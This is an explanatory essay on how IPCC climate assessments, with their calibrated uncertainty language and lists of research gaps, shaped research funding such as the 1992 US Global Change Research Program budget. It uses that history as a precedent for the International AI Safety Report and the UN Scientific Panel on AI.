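# IPCC assessments and climate research funding as a precedent for AI safety reports

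## What are the IPCC and the International AI Safety Report?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses published research on climate change for governments. It does not conduct or fund research, and its rules keep it from recommending policies. Even so, the public agencies and foundations that fund research have used its reports to find out what scientists do not yet know, and some have built whole programmes around those gaps. In 2024 a group of experts began to publish a similar assessment for artificial intelligence, the International AI Safety Report. It covers what the most capable AI systems can do, the risks they carry and ways to manage those risks, and it does not recommend policies either. AI safety funders therefore have roughly the kind of document that climate funders have had since 1990, and they can learn from how climate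 funders have used theirs.

### A panel of governments

Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), set up the IPCC in 1988. According to an IPCC factsheet, the Panel's purpose is to regularly assess the science of climate change, its impacts and future risks, and the options for adapting to it or limiting it. The Panel's members are governments. Any member state of the WMO or the UN may join, and 195 have done so. Their delegates take the major decisions in plenary meetings. The scientists who write the reports work for the Panel but are not members of it.

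The IPCC has three Working Groups, which cover the physical science of the climate (Working Group I), impacts, adaptation and vulnerability (Working Group II), and mitigation, meaning cutting emissions (Working Group III). Each writes one volume of an assessment report, and since the second assessment a shorter Synthesis Report has drawn the volumes together. The IPCC published its First Assessment Report in 1990 and later ones in 1995, 2001, 2007, 2013–14 and 2021–23. People in the field refer to them by number, such as AR4 or AR6, and AR7 is in preparation. According to *Reports*, Livingston's book chapter on how the IPCC produces its publications, the Panel had also issued 14 Special Reports on single topics and six Methodology Reports, which are technical guidelines, chiefly for counting national greenhouse gas emissions. The assessment volumes have grown with the literature, and Working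 Group I's went from around 400 pages in 1990 to more than 1,500 in 2021.

### From outline to approved text

Government delegates approve a report's outline in plenary before anyone writes a chapter, so governments influence the questions as well as the final wording. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the bureau of each Working Group, its elected leadership, makes the selection. Under the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (2008), each chapter team should reflect a range of views and regions, normally with two or more authors from developing countries. The IPCC does not pay authors, who keep their posts at universities and research institutes, and these institutions in effect pay for the writing.

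IPCC reports assess published research, most of it from peer-reviewed journals. Where experts disagree and more than one view has serious support, the reports must present the competing views and the arguments for each. They also use a fixed vocabulary, called calibrated language, to indicate how certain a finding is.

Two rounds of outside review follow. Experts comment on the first draft, normally over eight weeks. Governments and experts then comment on the second draft, with each government combining its comments into one set. Each chapter has two Review Editors who did not help write it and who oversee its revision. The authors answer every comment on both drafts, and the IPCC (2024) publishes the answers, so anyone can look up who objected to a sentence and how the objection was handled. Governments then comment in writing once more, on the Summary for Policymakers, which condenses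 the main findings into around 30 pages.

Then delegates and authors meet in plenary and agree on the summary's wording line by line. The IPCC uses the word "approval" only for this procedure. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) explains that member governments decide by consensus. If they cannot reach consensus, the plenary must explain the differing views and record them on request. Chapter leaders can be asked during the session to check that a proposed sentence still fits the evidence, because approval certifies that the summary is consistent with the underlying report.

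The report beneath gets a lighter endorsement, "acceptance". Delegates agree that the full text gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, without discussing its lines, and responsibility for the chapters stays with the authors. The 2008 procedures even prescribe a notice for the cover, to the effect that the Working Group has accepted the report "but not approved in detail". (The longer part of the Synthesis Report falls in between: governments "adopt" it section by section.)

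This process is slow, but governments think it worth the trouble because much of a report's authority rests on their endorsement. By endorsing a report, they acknowledge it as a definitive assessment, according to an IPCC factsheet on approval (IPCC, 2024). A minister cannot easily dismiss a sentence that the ministry's own delegate agreed to. But the session is also the last chance to change the summary. *The Politics of Approval*, a chapter on these sessions, describes the summaries as the IPCC's most widely circulated products, whose sentences are repeated in speeches, press coverage and negotiations. A research funder who wants to know in detail which processes scientists understand poorly has to go past the negotiated summary to the chapters and the Technical Summary, which governments accept without editing them line by line.

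### The rule on policy

The IPCC's basic rules are the Principles Governing IPCC Work, a short document that the Panel approved in 1998 and has amended several times. The version that the IPCC (2013) amended at its session in Batumi, Georgia, requires reports to be "neutral with respect to policy". It still lets authors cover whatever bears on how a particular policy would work, as long as they do so objectively. Working Group III would find it hard to write about mitigation without this exception.

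The IPCC originally had an explicit advisory role. In 1990 Working Group III had the job of assessing possible responses to climate change, and it called its volume *The IPCC Response Strategies*. A year later governments created a separate committee to negotiate what became the UN climate convention, and that committee took over the task of dealing with policy responses. Livingston, drawing on the political scientist Tora Skodvin, describes this as the moment when the IPCC could drop its advisory role and define its work as assessment. The IPCC's neutrality therefore came at least partly from this division of labour.

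The neutrality rule in the IPCC's Principles is better known in a different form, that IPCC reports are "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". That phrase isn't in the Principles. The IPCC later used it to describe itself, for instance in its factsheet from the sixth assessment cycle. The 2008 procedures use an intermediate wording, defining a Summary for Policymakers as "policy-relevant but policy-neutral". The two standards differ slightly, because neutrality applies to everything in a report, including what it covers and how it frames a choice, while a ban on prescription rules out only recommendations. Scholars dispute whether any assessment can be neutral in that sense. The popular phrase also makes relevance an aim, whereas the Principles state only that reports "may need to" deal with factors relevant to policy.

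Neither wording mentions research. The Principles neither require the IPCC to set research priorities nor forbid it from pointing out where the evidence is thin. Any influence the IPCC has had on research funding developed without an explicit mandate.

### Who pays for climate research

Governments fund most climate research, through agencies separate from the IPCC's plenary. In the United States, these include NASA, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, and the US Global Change Research Program (USGCRP) coordinates their climate work. European countries have their own research councils and ministries. The European Union also runs a joint programme, Horizon Europe for 2021 to 2027 and Horizon 2020 before it, through which the European Commission publishes calls for proposals (invitations to apply for money on a stated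 subject). The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) coordinates research internationally but is not a major funder.

The IPCC gives no grants. Its modest budget comes from voluntary contributions by member governments and pays for meetings, a small secretariat in Geneva and travel for experts from poorer countries. Its link to research funding is therefore indirect. Funders pay for studies, researchers publish them, and IPCC authors assess them and note what remains unclear. Funders may or may not fund work on those questions before the next assessment, five to seven years later.

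The Special Report on 1.5 °C of warming shows how much the IPCC depends on the rest of that loop. Governments requested the report when they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, with 1.5 °C as the limit to aspire to, and the IPCC published it in 2018. At the time of the request, little research existed on how a world at 1.5 °C would differ from one at 2 °C. The IPCC appealed to researchers for new studies and set a cut-off date, but it could not fund the work. Livingston reports that reviewers still found the available literature too thin, and that this limited how the authors could frame the report and which technological pathways to 1.5 °C they could identify.

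### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The attending countries, including China and the United States, agreed to support an international report on the capabilities and risks of "frontier AI", the most advanced general-purpose models. The report's founding text is the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement from the summit's second day. It names Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, as chair and describes the report's task, which is to summarise the best existing research without producing new material, to "identify areas of research priority", and to make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

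The AI report was commissioned from the start to name research priorities, a task with no counterpart in the IPCC's Principles. In other respects, its founders borrowed from the IPCC. When they published the report's working rules in February 2024, the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* credited the inspiration to best practice in similar initiatives "such as those of the IPCC". The rules themselves, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), state that reports will be neutral on policy issues and will not make policy recommendations, which is nearly a copy of the IPCC's own principle.

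The founders of the International AI Safety Report gave governments less control over its text than the IPCC does. Each participating country nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts and meets at least twice per report. The chair tries to bring the panel to consensus. If that fails, the chair decides, and a member who still disagrees may have the dissent noted in a footnote or an appendix. The chair also makes the final decisions on the report's scope, writers, and wording. Governments do not approve the summary, whereas at the IPCC they go through it line by line in a plenary.

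The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), lists advisory panel nominees from 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The United States took part in the 2024 panel but is not on this list. More than 100 experts contributed to the report. Just over 30 of them wrote it and "jointly had full discretion over its content". Under a disclaimer, the text need not reflect the views of any government that supported it. The secretariat, which handles administration, is mainly in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with a second team at Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal that Bengio founded. In *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the page that accompanied the first edition, the UK government committed to providing the secretariat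 only until the countries agreed on a long-term international home.

According to the same page, neither industry nor government had any influence over the content. Bengio and the writers did have the final say, but both industry and government were involved. The British government commissioned the report and owns the copyright, and staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers of the 2026 draft. The writers' right to reject comments protects the text.

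The AI report has no approval session, and the main benefit is speed. An interim version came out in May 2024, about six months after Bletchley, followed by the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. In October 2025 the team began adding short Key Updates between editions because, according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), the field moves too fast for a single annual report. The first covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The second followed in November, when Bengio (2025) and 68 co-authors reviewed technical safeguards and risk management in *International AI Safety Report 2025*. This pace also means relying on some sources that have not been peer reviewed, which the 2024 rules allow if they are of high quality.

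The report's scope has also narrowed, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations body. The 2025 edition included bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition is limited to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel on AI) on 26 August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years, and limited it to non-military AI. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), makes the panel's main product an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report, which turns the IPCC's slogan into a legal mandate. In March 2026 the members elected Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino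 journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, and that July they issued a preliminary report. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, nobody at the UN reviews or approves their findings. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that those countries wanted some channel for government guidance and richer countries opposed it.

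### Research priorities and the ban on advice

All three bodies are barred, in some form, from recommending policy. But public research funding is itself a matter of policy. A ministry that funds work on one problem and not another is choosing what the public needs to know, and that choice has winners and losers. The Bletchley statement calls for research priorities in one sentence and rules out policy recommendations in the next, and its drafters evidently saw no conflict. The IPCC had no such request, but funders read its reports for priorities anyway. Can an assessment that may not recommend policy guide research funders?

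## How does an IPCC report say what is not yet known?

The IPCC openly guided research funders in its first report. The Principles of 1998 leave research out, but the Panel's original 1988 mandate covered it. The mandate's first item, quoted in Working Group I's short history of the Panel in AR4 (IPCC, 2007), was to identify "uncertainties and gaps in our present knowledge" and to prepare a short-term plan of action for filling them.

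The resolution that founded the Panel, WMO's *Res. 4 (EC-XL)* (1988), is less definite. In it, the WMO's Executive Council acknowledged a need to promote research "aimed at closing gaps" in the understanding of climate, but it gave the Panel only two jobs, to assess the science and to formulate response strategies. According to IPCC (1989), the report of the Panel's Bureau meeting in February 1989, the Bureau agreed that Working Group I's volume would include "recommendations for priority areas for further research".

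### The action plan of 1990

*Narrowing the Uncertainties*, McBean and McCarthy's final chapter in the 1990 volume, begins with the limits of climate predictions at the time. Estimates of how much the planet would warm for a given increase in greenhouse gases differed by a factor of three. Regional predictions were so poor that they had "little meaning for any particular location". Scientists also could not say when the expected changes would arrive, or how much the climate varied on its own.

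McBean and McCarthy picked five areas from the ten chapters before theirs as the most critical. For each, they named international programmes already running or being planned. These belonged either to the WCRP, which dealt with the physics of climate, or to the International Geosphere-Biosphere Programme (IGBP), founded in 1986 to study the biology and chemistry.

| Critical area | What scientists could not yet do | Main programmes named |
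|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas sources and sinks | Account for the carbon that air, ocean and vegetation exchange | Joint Global Ocean Flux Study; International Global Atmospheric Chemistry Programme |
| Clouds and radiation | Separate the effects of different cloud types at different heights | Global Energy and Water Cycle Experiment (GEWEX) |
| Precipitation and evaporation | Measure either one for the whole globe | GEWEX; Biospheric Aspects of the Hydrological Cycle |
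| Ocean heat | Say how fast heat sinks into the upper 1,000 metres | World Ocean Circulation Experiment (WOCE) |
| Ecosystems | Predict how changing vegetation would feed back on the climate | Global Change and Terrestrial Ecosystems |

The plan was most specific about ocean heat. McBean and McCarthy reasoned that if only the atmosphere and the upper ocean had been responding to greenhouse gases, the Earth's surface would already have been 1 to 2 °C warmer than in the nineteenth century. It had warmed by only about half a degree, because the deeper ocean was taking up heat at a rate that nobody knew well. To work out that rate, oceanographers needed models of the whole ocean's circulation, and measurements at all depths to test them. WOCE would collect the measurements between 1990 and 1995. It called for 25 ship-years of surveys, plus satellites due for launch between 1991 and 1994 to measure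 sea-surface height and wind. The ships would also sample chemicals that had entered the sea at known times over the past century, so that scientists could estimate how slowly the deep water renews itself. McBean and McCarthy noted that nobody had yet arranged to keep measuring after WOCE ended.

The IPCC expected the uncertainties to narrow over anything from several years to more than a decade. Those about clouds would be among the slowest to narrow, because the Global Energy and Water Cycle Experiment (GEWEX) depended on satellites that would not launch until 1997 to 2000. GEWEX would then observe for about five years, and scientists would need several more to interpret the results, so answers were not expected until well into the 2000s.

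McBean and McCarthy did not estimate what this research would cost. They asked government funding agencies to recognise how much money and how many people the work would take, and to "make the necessary commitments". In the United States, federal agencies were already assembling their own programme. McBean and McCarthy gave "highest priority" to four of the five research areas: clouds and radiation, the water cycle, the oceans, and the sources and sinks of greenhouse gases. Only ecosystem research ranked lower, so the ranking gave little help to an agency that could fund only half the list.

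McBean and McCarthy also had a stake in the programmes they recommended. McBean chaired the scientific committee that steered the WCRP, and McCarthy chaired the IGBP's. Several of the projects predated the IPCC, and they wrote that the programmes were the result of many years of planning. They deliberately concentrated on questions that needed large experiments and observing systems, because these needed international coordination. So the chapter mostly endorsed, under an intergovernmental name, what the organisers of big science already wanted to do, rather than identifying new gaps. This helped funders, because someone had already planned the ships, satellites and dates.

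### From a plan to a list

Working Group I ended its 1995 and 2001 volumes with a milder version of the chapter, called "Advancing Our Understanding". The summary that governments approved in 2001 still listed priorities for further work, including reversing the decline of the world's observing networks. The 2007 report, AR4, had no such chapter.

Why the IPCC abandoned its plan of action is unclear. AR4 quotes the plan as part of the IPCC's 1988 mandate but gives no reason for abandoning it. According to IPCC (1994), the Bureau wanted the Panel to remain "an independent scientific-technical body", but that can hardly be the explanation, since research priorities stayed in the reports for years afterwards. Perhaps the international programmes no longer needed an IPCC chapter for their plans because they published their own, but this is a guess.

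Working Group I replaced the chapter with a list. Its *Technical Summary* for AR4 ended with a section called "Robust Findings and Key Uncertainties", and the equivalent section in AR5 (2013) was called "Key Uncertainties". The AR5 list has twelve entries on observations, then others on what drives climate change, how the climate system works and projections. Each entry is a sentence or two, followed by the numbers of the chapter sections that give the detail. Working Group I warned that the list was not comprehensive.

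One entry in the 2013 report concerns the ocean below 2,000 metres, where a shortage of measurements still hampered estimates of how much heat and carbon the ocean had taken up. The entry refers the reader to three chapter sections and a box, whereas McBean and McCarthy in 1990 would have proposed a programme, a fleet and a launch schedule to fill the gap.

Working Group II instead asked for gaps chapter by chapter, because what scientists don't know about impacts varies so much from place to place. Under the outline for AR4, each regional chapter was to finish with "key uncertainties, confidence levels, unknowns, research gaps and priorities". For AR5, the IPCC background paper on the proposed outline listed "research and data gaps" among the core elements of every sectoral and regional chapter, but no longer included the word "priorities". The AR5 chapter on Asia shows its gaps in a grid,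 with economic sectors and natural systems down the side and subregions across the top, marked to show where the chapter team found plenty of information and where it found little or none. A funder can read the grid quickly, but an empty cell may mean either that nobody has studied the subject or that nobody has published in a journal the team could find.

In AR6 the gap statements are more scattered. Working Group I's Technical Summary has no list of key uncertainties, so a reader has to collect them from the chapters. Several Working Group III chapters, including the one on agriculture and forests, end with a section headed "Knowledge Gaps", and Working Group II's chapter on small islands ends with "Research Gaps". The tidiest example from the same cycle is in the 2018 Special Report on 1.5 °C, whose chapter on the global response ends with a table of gaps that covers cutting emissions,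 adapting to warming, removing carbon dioxide from the air and reflecting sunlight back into space.

### How authors arrive at "low confidence"

IPCC authors express much of what is not yet known through calibrated language in the findings, outside these lists, so a funder has to know how they assign the terms.

In 1990 the IPCC had no fixed terms for uncertainty. Working Group I estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1.5 to 4.5 °C of warming, but did not say how likely the true figure was to fall in that range. Authors received common guidance on uncertainty while drafting the 2001 report. Since the Fourth Assessment Report (AR4), they have distinguished carefully between confidence, which is how well founded a statement is, and likelihood, which is the chance of an outcome. For example, Working Group I explained in AR4 that one can have high confidence that a throw of two dice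 is extremely unlikely to give two sixes.

AR4's authors expressed confidence as odds. "High confidence" meant about 8 chances in 10 of being correct and "low confidence" about 2 in 10. In AR5 they dropped the numbers. Working Group I explained in the IPCC's *Technical Summary* for that report that confidence is a qualitative judgement, which authors have since reached in steps:

1. They rate the evidence (data, theory, models, expert judgement) by its type, amount, quality and consistency. CCfCS's *IPCC AR5 WGI*, a briefing on the report, lists the grades as limited, medium and robust.
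2. They rate how far the different sources agree, as low, medium or high.
3. They combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence rises with evidence and agreement, but no formula fixes the result.
4. If they can also put a probability on the finding, they add a likelihood term. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%.

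Working Group I's summary for AR6, which governments approved in August 2021, gives different levels of certainty for its findings on tropical cyclones. It is *likely* that the share of cyclones that are major (Category 3 to 5) has increased worldwide over the last four decades. Natural variability alone cannot explain that increase and a related northward shift in the Pacific (*medium confidence*). There is *low confidence* in long-term trends in the number of cyclones of all strengths.

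"Likely" here applies to the rise in a proportion over a period with good satellite coverage, and it leaves up to a one-in-three chance that the proportion did not rise. "Medium confidence" applies to the judgment that natural variability is not enough to explain the changes. Either the evidence or the agreement falls short of what high confidence requires.

A funder is most likely to misread the last part, which concerns the total number of storms over a much longer period. It means that the direction of any change is unknown, not that the count has probably stayed level. Before satellites, many storms formed and ended over open ocean without being recorded, so a rising count may reflect only better observation. AR5 had reached much the same conclusion about century-long changes, "after accounting for past changes in observing capabilities". A new satellite would not help much, because the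 missing storms are in the past. A funder who wanted to reduce the uncertainty would do better to pay for the recovery of old ships' logs, or for geologists to look for the traces that storms leave in coastal sediment.

### Why the label is not enough

The kind of research that could raise low confidence depends on why confidence is low. AR5 reported low confidence even in whether floods worldwide had become larger or smaller, or more or less frequent, because evidence was lacking. Funding for river gauges and for digitising old records would address that fairly directly.

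The evidence on future sea level in AR5 was conflicting. Process-based models simulate what raises the sea, such as the expansion of warming water and the melting of glaciers. "Semi-empirical" models instead extrapolate from how sea level has followed temperature in the past. Some semi-empirical projections overlapped with the process-based ones, and others were about twice as high. AR5 reported no consensus on whether the semi-empirical projections were reliable and assigned them low confidence. Funding more projections of either kind would add little here. It would be more useful to fund both groups of modelers to reproduce the same period of the past and find out where their results differ.

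Then there are questions that stay open although scientists have plenty of data and have worked on them for decades. How airborne particles (aerosols) change clouds is one. AR5's authors reported that the uncertainty remained large despite a better understanding of some of the processes and despite global satellite monitoring. A two-year grant for another study of the usual kind is unlikely to change that, and a funder has to be ready to back new instruments or new methods for a long time, with a fair chance of disappointment. (Clouds and ice sheets have since moved at very different speeds.)

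A single confidence label can also cover several gaps in knowledge at once. AR5 assigned low confidence to the claim that human influence had changed tropical cyclones, because there were too few observations, too little physical understanding of the link, and too little agreement between studies. A funder who acted on the label alone might pay for more observations and still be left with the other two problems.

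The meaning of "low confidence" has also changed between reports. AR4 expressed confidence as the odds of being correct, so its authors gave "low confidence" to statements they thought were probably wrong. Since AR5, the term has meant that authors cannot yet support a statement well. AR4's authors were also told to use low ratings only for areas of major concern, so a poorly understood subject that seemed minor could end up with no rating. Comparing the number of low-confidence findings across reports would therefore be a misleading way to measure how many gaps remain.

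### What a funder still has to find out

A research programme needs more than a well-explained gap in knowledge. Most of what later reports leave out is the information that McBean and McCarthy supplied, though imperfectly, in 1990.

The most obvious omission in AR5 is a ranking of its key uncertainties, and a reader can only occasionally infer one. AR5 reports that aerosols were the dominant contributor to the uncertainty in humanity's total effect on the planet's energy balance, which suggests that progress on aerosols would sharpen many other estimates. The entry on the thickness of Antarctic sea ice gives no similar indication of its importance. Confidence levels can't replace a ranking, because they measure how much scientists know and not how much depends on it. Research on how high the sea will rise on a crowded coast, where confidence is medium, may well deserve more money than research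 on a low-confidence question that affects no decision.

The lists of gaps also leave out what it would cost to fill each one. Instruments that can measure the deep ocean need ships, factories and years of upkeep, while two researchers with existing data might settle a disagreement between statistical methods. A list can give each of these gaps a single sentence. McBean and McCarthy gave no sums of money, but they did give a figure of 25 ship-years, which a ministry could price.

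The calibrated vocabulary also has no term for tractability, meaning whether five years of work would answer a question. Low confidence describes the evidence available when the report's literature review ended. It may last because nobody has tried to answer the question, or because the necessary records no longer exist. McBean and McCarthy's estimate of several years to more than a decade was at least a forecast that a funder could plan around and later check.

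Finally, the reports do not say who should pay for the missing research. Research agencies mostly fund projects with an end date, but many of the uncertainties AR5 listed under observations call for measurements that continue indefinitely, which are the job of a weather service or space agency with a standing budget. WOCE had already run into this problem in 1990. When a report notes that a time series is too short, it leaves open which of these bodies should extend it, and in which country. The WCRP and Working Group I started turning AR5's uncertainties into research priorities only at a separate workshop in Bern in 2014.

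## Did the United States fund what the IPCC said was unknown?

Within months of the IPCC's first report, the United States planned its climate research budget around the uncertainties the IPCC had identified. President George H. W. Bush's budget proposal for fiscal 1992, which began in October 1991, came with a supplement on climate research, the Committee on Earth and Environmental Sciences' *Our Changing Planet*. The committee ran the USGCRP, and its members were officials from federal agencies, most of which paid for such research. *Our Changing Planet* said that the programme "responds to the most critical scientific uncertainties" that the IPCC had identified, and asked for $1,186 million, $232 million more than the year before.

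Funders seldom state so plainly where their priorities came from. Anyone can test the claim because the committee published a plan under the same title every year, including two before the IPCC reported.

### Six uncertainties and four themes

The committee listed six uncertainties. It described four of them (the sources and sinks of greenhouse gases, clouds, oceans and polar ice sheets) in almost the same words as Working Group I's 1990 summary. The other two were land-surface hydrology (how water moves through soils and rivers) and how ecosystems respond to climate change. Every uncertainty except the ice sheets also matches a critical area in McBean and McCarthy's closing chapter of the 1990 volume.

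The committee grouped the research into four themes and gave a sum for each, because agencies do not budget by uncertainty. It did not say which uncertainty belonged to which theme, but its descriptions make this fairly clear.

| IPCC uncertainty | USGCRP theme | Fiscal 1991 ($ million) | Requested for 1992 ($ million) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clouds and radiation; oceans; land-surface hydrology; polar ice sheets | Global Water and Energy Cycles | 417.3 | 521.2 | 25% |
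| Sources and sinks of greenhouse gases | Global Carbon Cycle | 129.9 | 162.8 | 25% |
| Ecological dynamics | Ecological Systems and Population Dynamics | 105.8 | 146.9 | 39% |
| All six, through better models | Climate Modeling and Prediction | 59.8 | 95.4 | 60% |
| None | Other research, such as ozone, volcanoes and the sun | 240.9 | 259.2 | 8% |
| | **Total** | **953.7** | **1,185.5** | **24%** |

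The four themes accounted for 92% of the proposed increase, so on paper the budget followed the IPCC. How much each gap received is harder to tell, because four of the six fall under water and energy and the committee did not divide that sum among them. The requests for individual projects give some idea. The Department of Energy asked for $24.2 million, up from $16.8 million, for a programme that measures how clouds affect sunlight and heat. The National Science Foundation asked for $16.5 million, up from $12.3 million, for WOCE, the ocean survey that McBean and McCarthy had recommended.

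Over 60% of the programme's increase was for the Earth Observing System (EOS), a set of satellites meant to watch the whole planet for 15 years. NASA was starting work on it, and the Committee on Earth and Environmental Sciences requested $336 million for it, $145 million more than in 1991. To support the request, the committee printed a list that matched EOS instruments to the six uncertainties. One instrument, an imager called MODIS, appears under five of them. The committee could name only three instruments for polar ice sheets, and NASA was still deciding whether to fly any of them.

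EOS was older than the IPCC's list of uncertainties. *Our Changing Planet* of January 1989, the first plan in the series, had already described EOS as a possible new initiative. Two years later the same committee, which had been called the Committee on Earth Sciences in 1989, matched EOS instruments to the IPCC's uncertainties. It was finding new reasons for hardware that NASA already wanted. The reasons may have been good ones, since clouds and oceans do need global measurement, but this matching can't show that the IPCC's findings led anyone to choose an instrument.

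### What Congress granted

Congress gave the programme $1,110 million for fiscal 1992, according to *Our Changing Planet*, the Committee on Earth and Environmental Sciences' plan for fiscal 1993. This was 16% more than in 1991 but $76 million less than the committee had requested. The cuts to the request were very uneven.

| Agency | Fiscal 1991 ($ million) | Requested for 1992 ($ million) | Granted for 1992 ($ million) |
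|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 651.6 | 772.6 | 755.9 |
| National Science Foundation | 87.1 | 118.5 | 108.5 |
| Department of Energy | 65.6 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | 47.0 | 78.0 | 47.0 |
| Department of Agriculture | 38.6 | 53.2 | 44.3 |
| Department of the Interior | 36.6 | 46.4 | 39.4 |
| Others | 27.2 | 39.8 | 37.7 |
| **Total** | **953.7** | **1,185.5** | **1,109.8** |

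NASA received 98% of its request. NOAA had hoped to grow by two-thirds and received no increase. For 1992 it had planned to almost double its spending on climate modelling and to add observations of the upper ocean, both of which bear directly on gaps the IPCC had named. The committee again asked for almost the same sum for NOAA the following year.

The USGCRP has no budget of its own. It groups programmes in separate agencies, and Congress funds each agency through its normal appropriation. The committee could sort its request by scientific theme, but Congress did not allocate money by theme, so it held no single vote on whether to prioritise clouds over ecosystems.

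The published figures do not allow a reliable comparison between what was requested for each theme and what it received. The fiscal 1993 plan implies that the carbon theme had about $202 million in 1992, well above the $163 million requested, even though Congress cut the total that year. Agencies must have moved projects between themes in the meantime. The programme's early growth is hard to measure for a similar reason. The Committee on Earth Sciences proposed $190.5 million for fiscal 1990, but a year later it gave the figure for that year as $659.3 million. A footnote in its fiscal 1991 plan, *Our Changing Planet*, explains that most of the difference came from reclassifying existing NASA programmes.

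### Priorities older than the IPCC

The fiscal 1991 plan went to Congress in early 1990, before the IPCC had finished its first report, so it shows what the agencies wanted without the IPCC's list. The plan already included, in some form, all six of the uncertainties the IPCC later listed. The Committee on Earth Sciences organised its climate research around policy questions. It asked how clouds affect the planet's heat budget, how the oceans store and carry heat, and how a changing climate would alter rain, soil moisture and ice on land. On greenhouse gases, it asked how much carbon dioxide the oceans and vegetation absorb and where the extra methane and nitrous oxide come from. Ecosystems were the third of its seven fields of research.

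Clouds were already the committee's top priority in climate research because, it wrote, there was "little disagreement" that climate models simulated them badly. The committee ranked topics within each field in what it called its priority framework, and the fiscal 1992 plan repeated the same entries in the same order. The Committee on Earth and Environmental Sciences wrote that the framework had guided its planning "as in previous years", and that it had used the IPCC's results to make sure the programme addressed the most important policy questions.

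The agencies had been working on these ideas for most of a decade. The National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, trace the programme to a 1982 NASA workshop on whether the Earth would stay habitable. In 1987 NASA, NOAA and the National Science Foundation sent the White House budget office a joint letter proposing to present their global change budgets together. *The US government and global environmental change research*, a case study of the programme's founding, says the agencies' ideas were well advanced by the mid-1980s. *Reducing Uncertainties*, an Academies panel's review of the fiscal 1991 plan, credited the plan's priorities to seven years of reports by the Academies, NASA and international planners.

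Some of those planners, including McBean and McCarthy, also shaped the IPCC's list. The US committee consulted the plans of their two programmes, the WCRP and the IGBP, when it wrote its own, and it gave priority to eight of the programmes' projects, including WOCE and GEWEX, in its fiscal 1992 plan. The IPCC's list and the American one are similar partly because they drew on the same people, so the similarity alone is weak evidence that the IPCC influenced the budget.

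The funding figures support the same conclusion. The President requested 57% more money for the programme for fiscal 1991 and, after the IPCC had reported, 24% more for fiscal 1992. Climate and water research's share of the programme rose steadily, from 44% in 1990 to 47% in 1991 and 49% in the 1992 request, with no visible break when the IPCC published.

Some priorities did change. In January 1989 the Committee on Earth Sciences defined global change so broadly that it included earthquakes, soil acidity and the loss of genetic diversity. By fiscal 1992 the committee's highest priority was whether and how much human activities were changing the climate. Modelling became a separate theme and received the largest percentage increase. Ice sheets, which had come under the last entry in the framework's climate column, became one of six named uncertainties.

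The committee narrowed the programme mainly because of money. A federal agreement to reduce the deficit had left it with less than it had planned for, and it wrote that this had led it to pursue a more focused programme over the next five years. This is probably where the IPCC mattered most. The agencies would have studied clouds, oceans and carbon anyway, but the IPCC's list helped them decide what to protect when they could not afford everything. Because the list came from an intergovernmental panel, it also helped them defend their choices.

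The committee's selection rules further limited the IPCC's influence. It favoured work that was ready to start and likely to give early results, and it funded existing high-priority programmes before new ones. In the fiscal 1993 plan, the Committee on Earth and Environmental Sciences gave high priority to a study of the tropical oceans partly because the project was mature and already producing results. That study was mainly about El Niño, the Pacific warming that disturbs weather every few years, while the IPCC's question was how fast the deep ocean takes up heat over decades. Under such rules, a newly identified gap is most likely to be funded if someone already has a project that fits it.

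The narrower focus on the IPCC's list also did little to correct weaknesses that the National Academies panel saw in the agencies' plan. The panel had endorsed the 1991 priorities but warned the agencies to look beyond the climate. It judged that the plan dealt inadequately, or not at all, with biodiversity loss and with the human causes of global change and responses to it.

### Usable information

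In 1990 Congress gave the programme a legal basis, the Global Change Research Act. The Act required the programme to produce knowledge "readily usable by policymakers" who were trying to prevent global change, limit it or adapt to it.

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who wrote his doctoral thesis on the Act and published a two-part history of the programme in 2000, concluded that the committee had failed at this. His *Usable information for policy* (1995) reports that the failure was partly why a new committee replaced the old one in 1994. He blames a breakdown in how Congress made the law, the outlook of the people involved, and the structure of American science policy since the Second World War.

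The committee's budgets support the charge. Its January 1989 plan proposed $22 million for research on "human interactions", about an eighth of the total, and roughly two-thirds of the $22 million was for policy studies. When the committee reclassified its programmes a year later, the figure for the same year was $4.8 million, less than 1% of the new total, and the Environmental Protection Agency's policy studies no longer appeared in the table. Congress provided $4.7 million for economics research in fiscal 1992, out of $1,110 million. The Committee on Earth and Environmental Sciences warned that its economics research was "in danger of failing to meet the immediate demands of the policy process" because funding had lagged behind the need.

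The committee's main themes did not cover what the possible responses to climate change cost or how well they work, which a government deciding whether to tax carbon would have wanted to know. The way the committee read the IPCC's report may have contributed to this gap. It took its six uncertainties from Working Groups I and II, on climate science and impacts, and none from Working Group III's volume on possible responses. It did draw on the IPCC's discussions, along with a White House conference, for its small economics programme.

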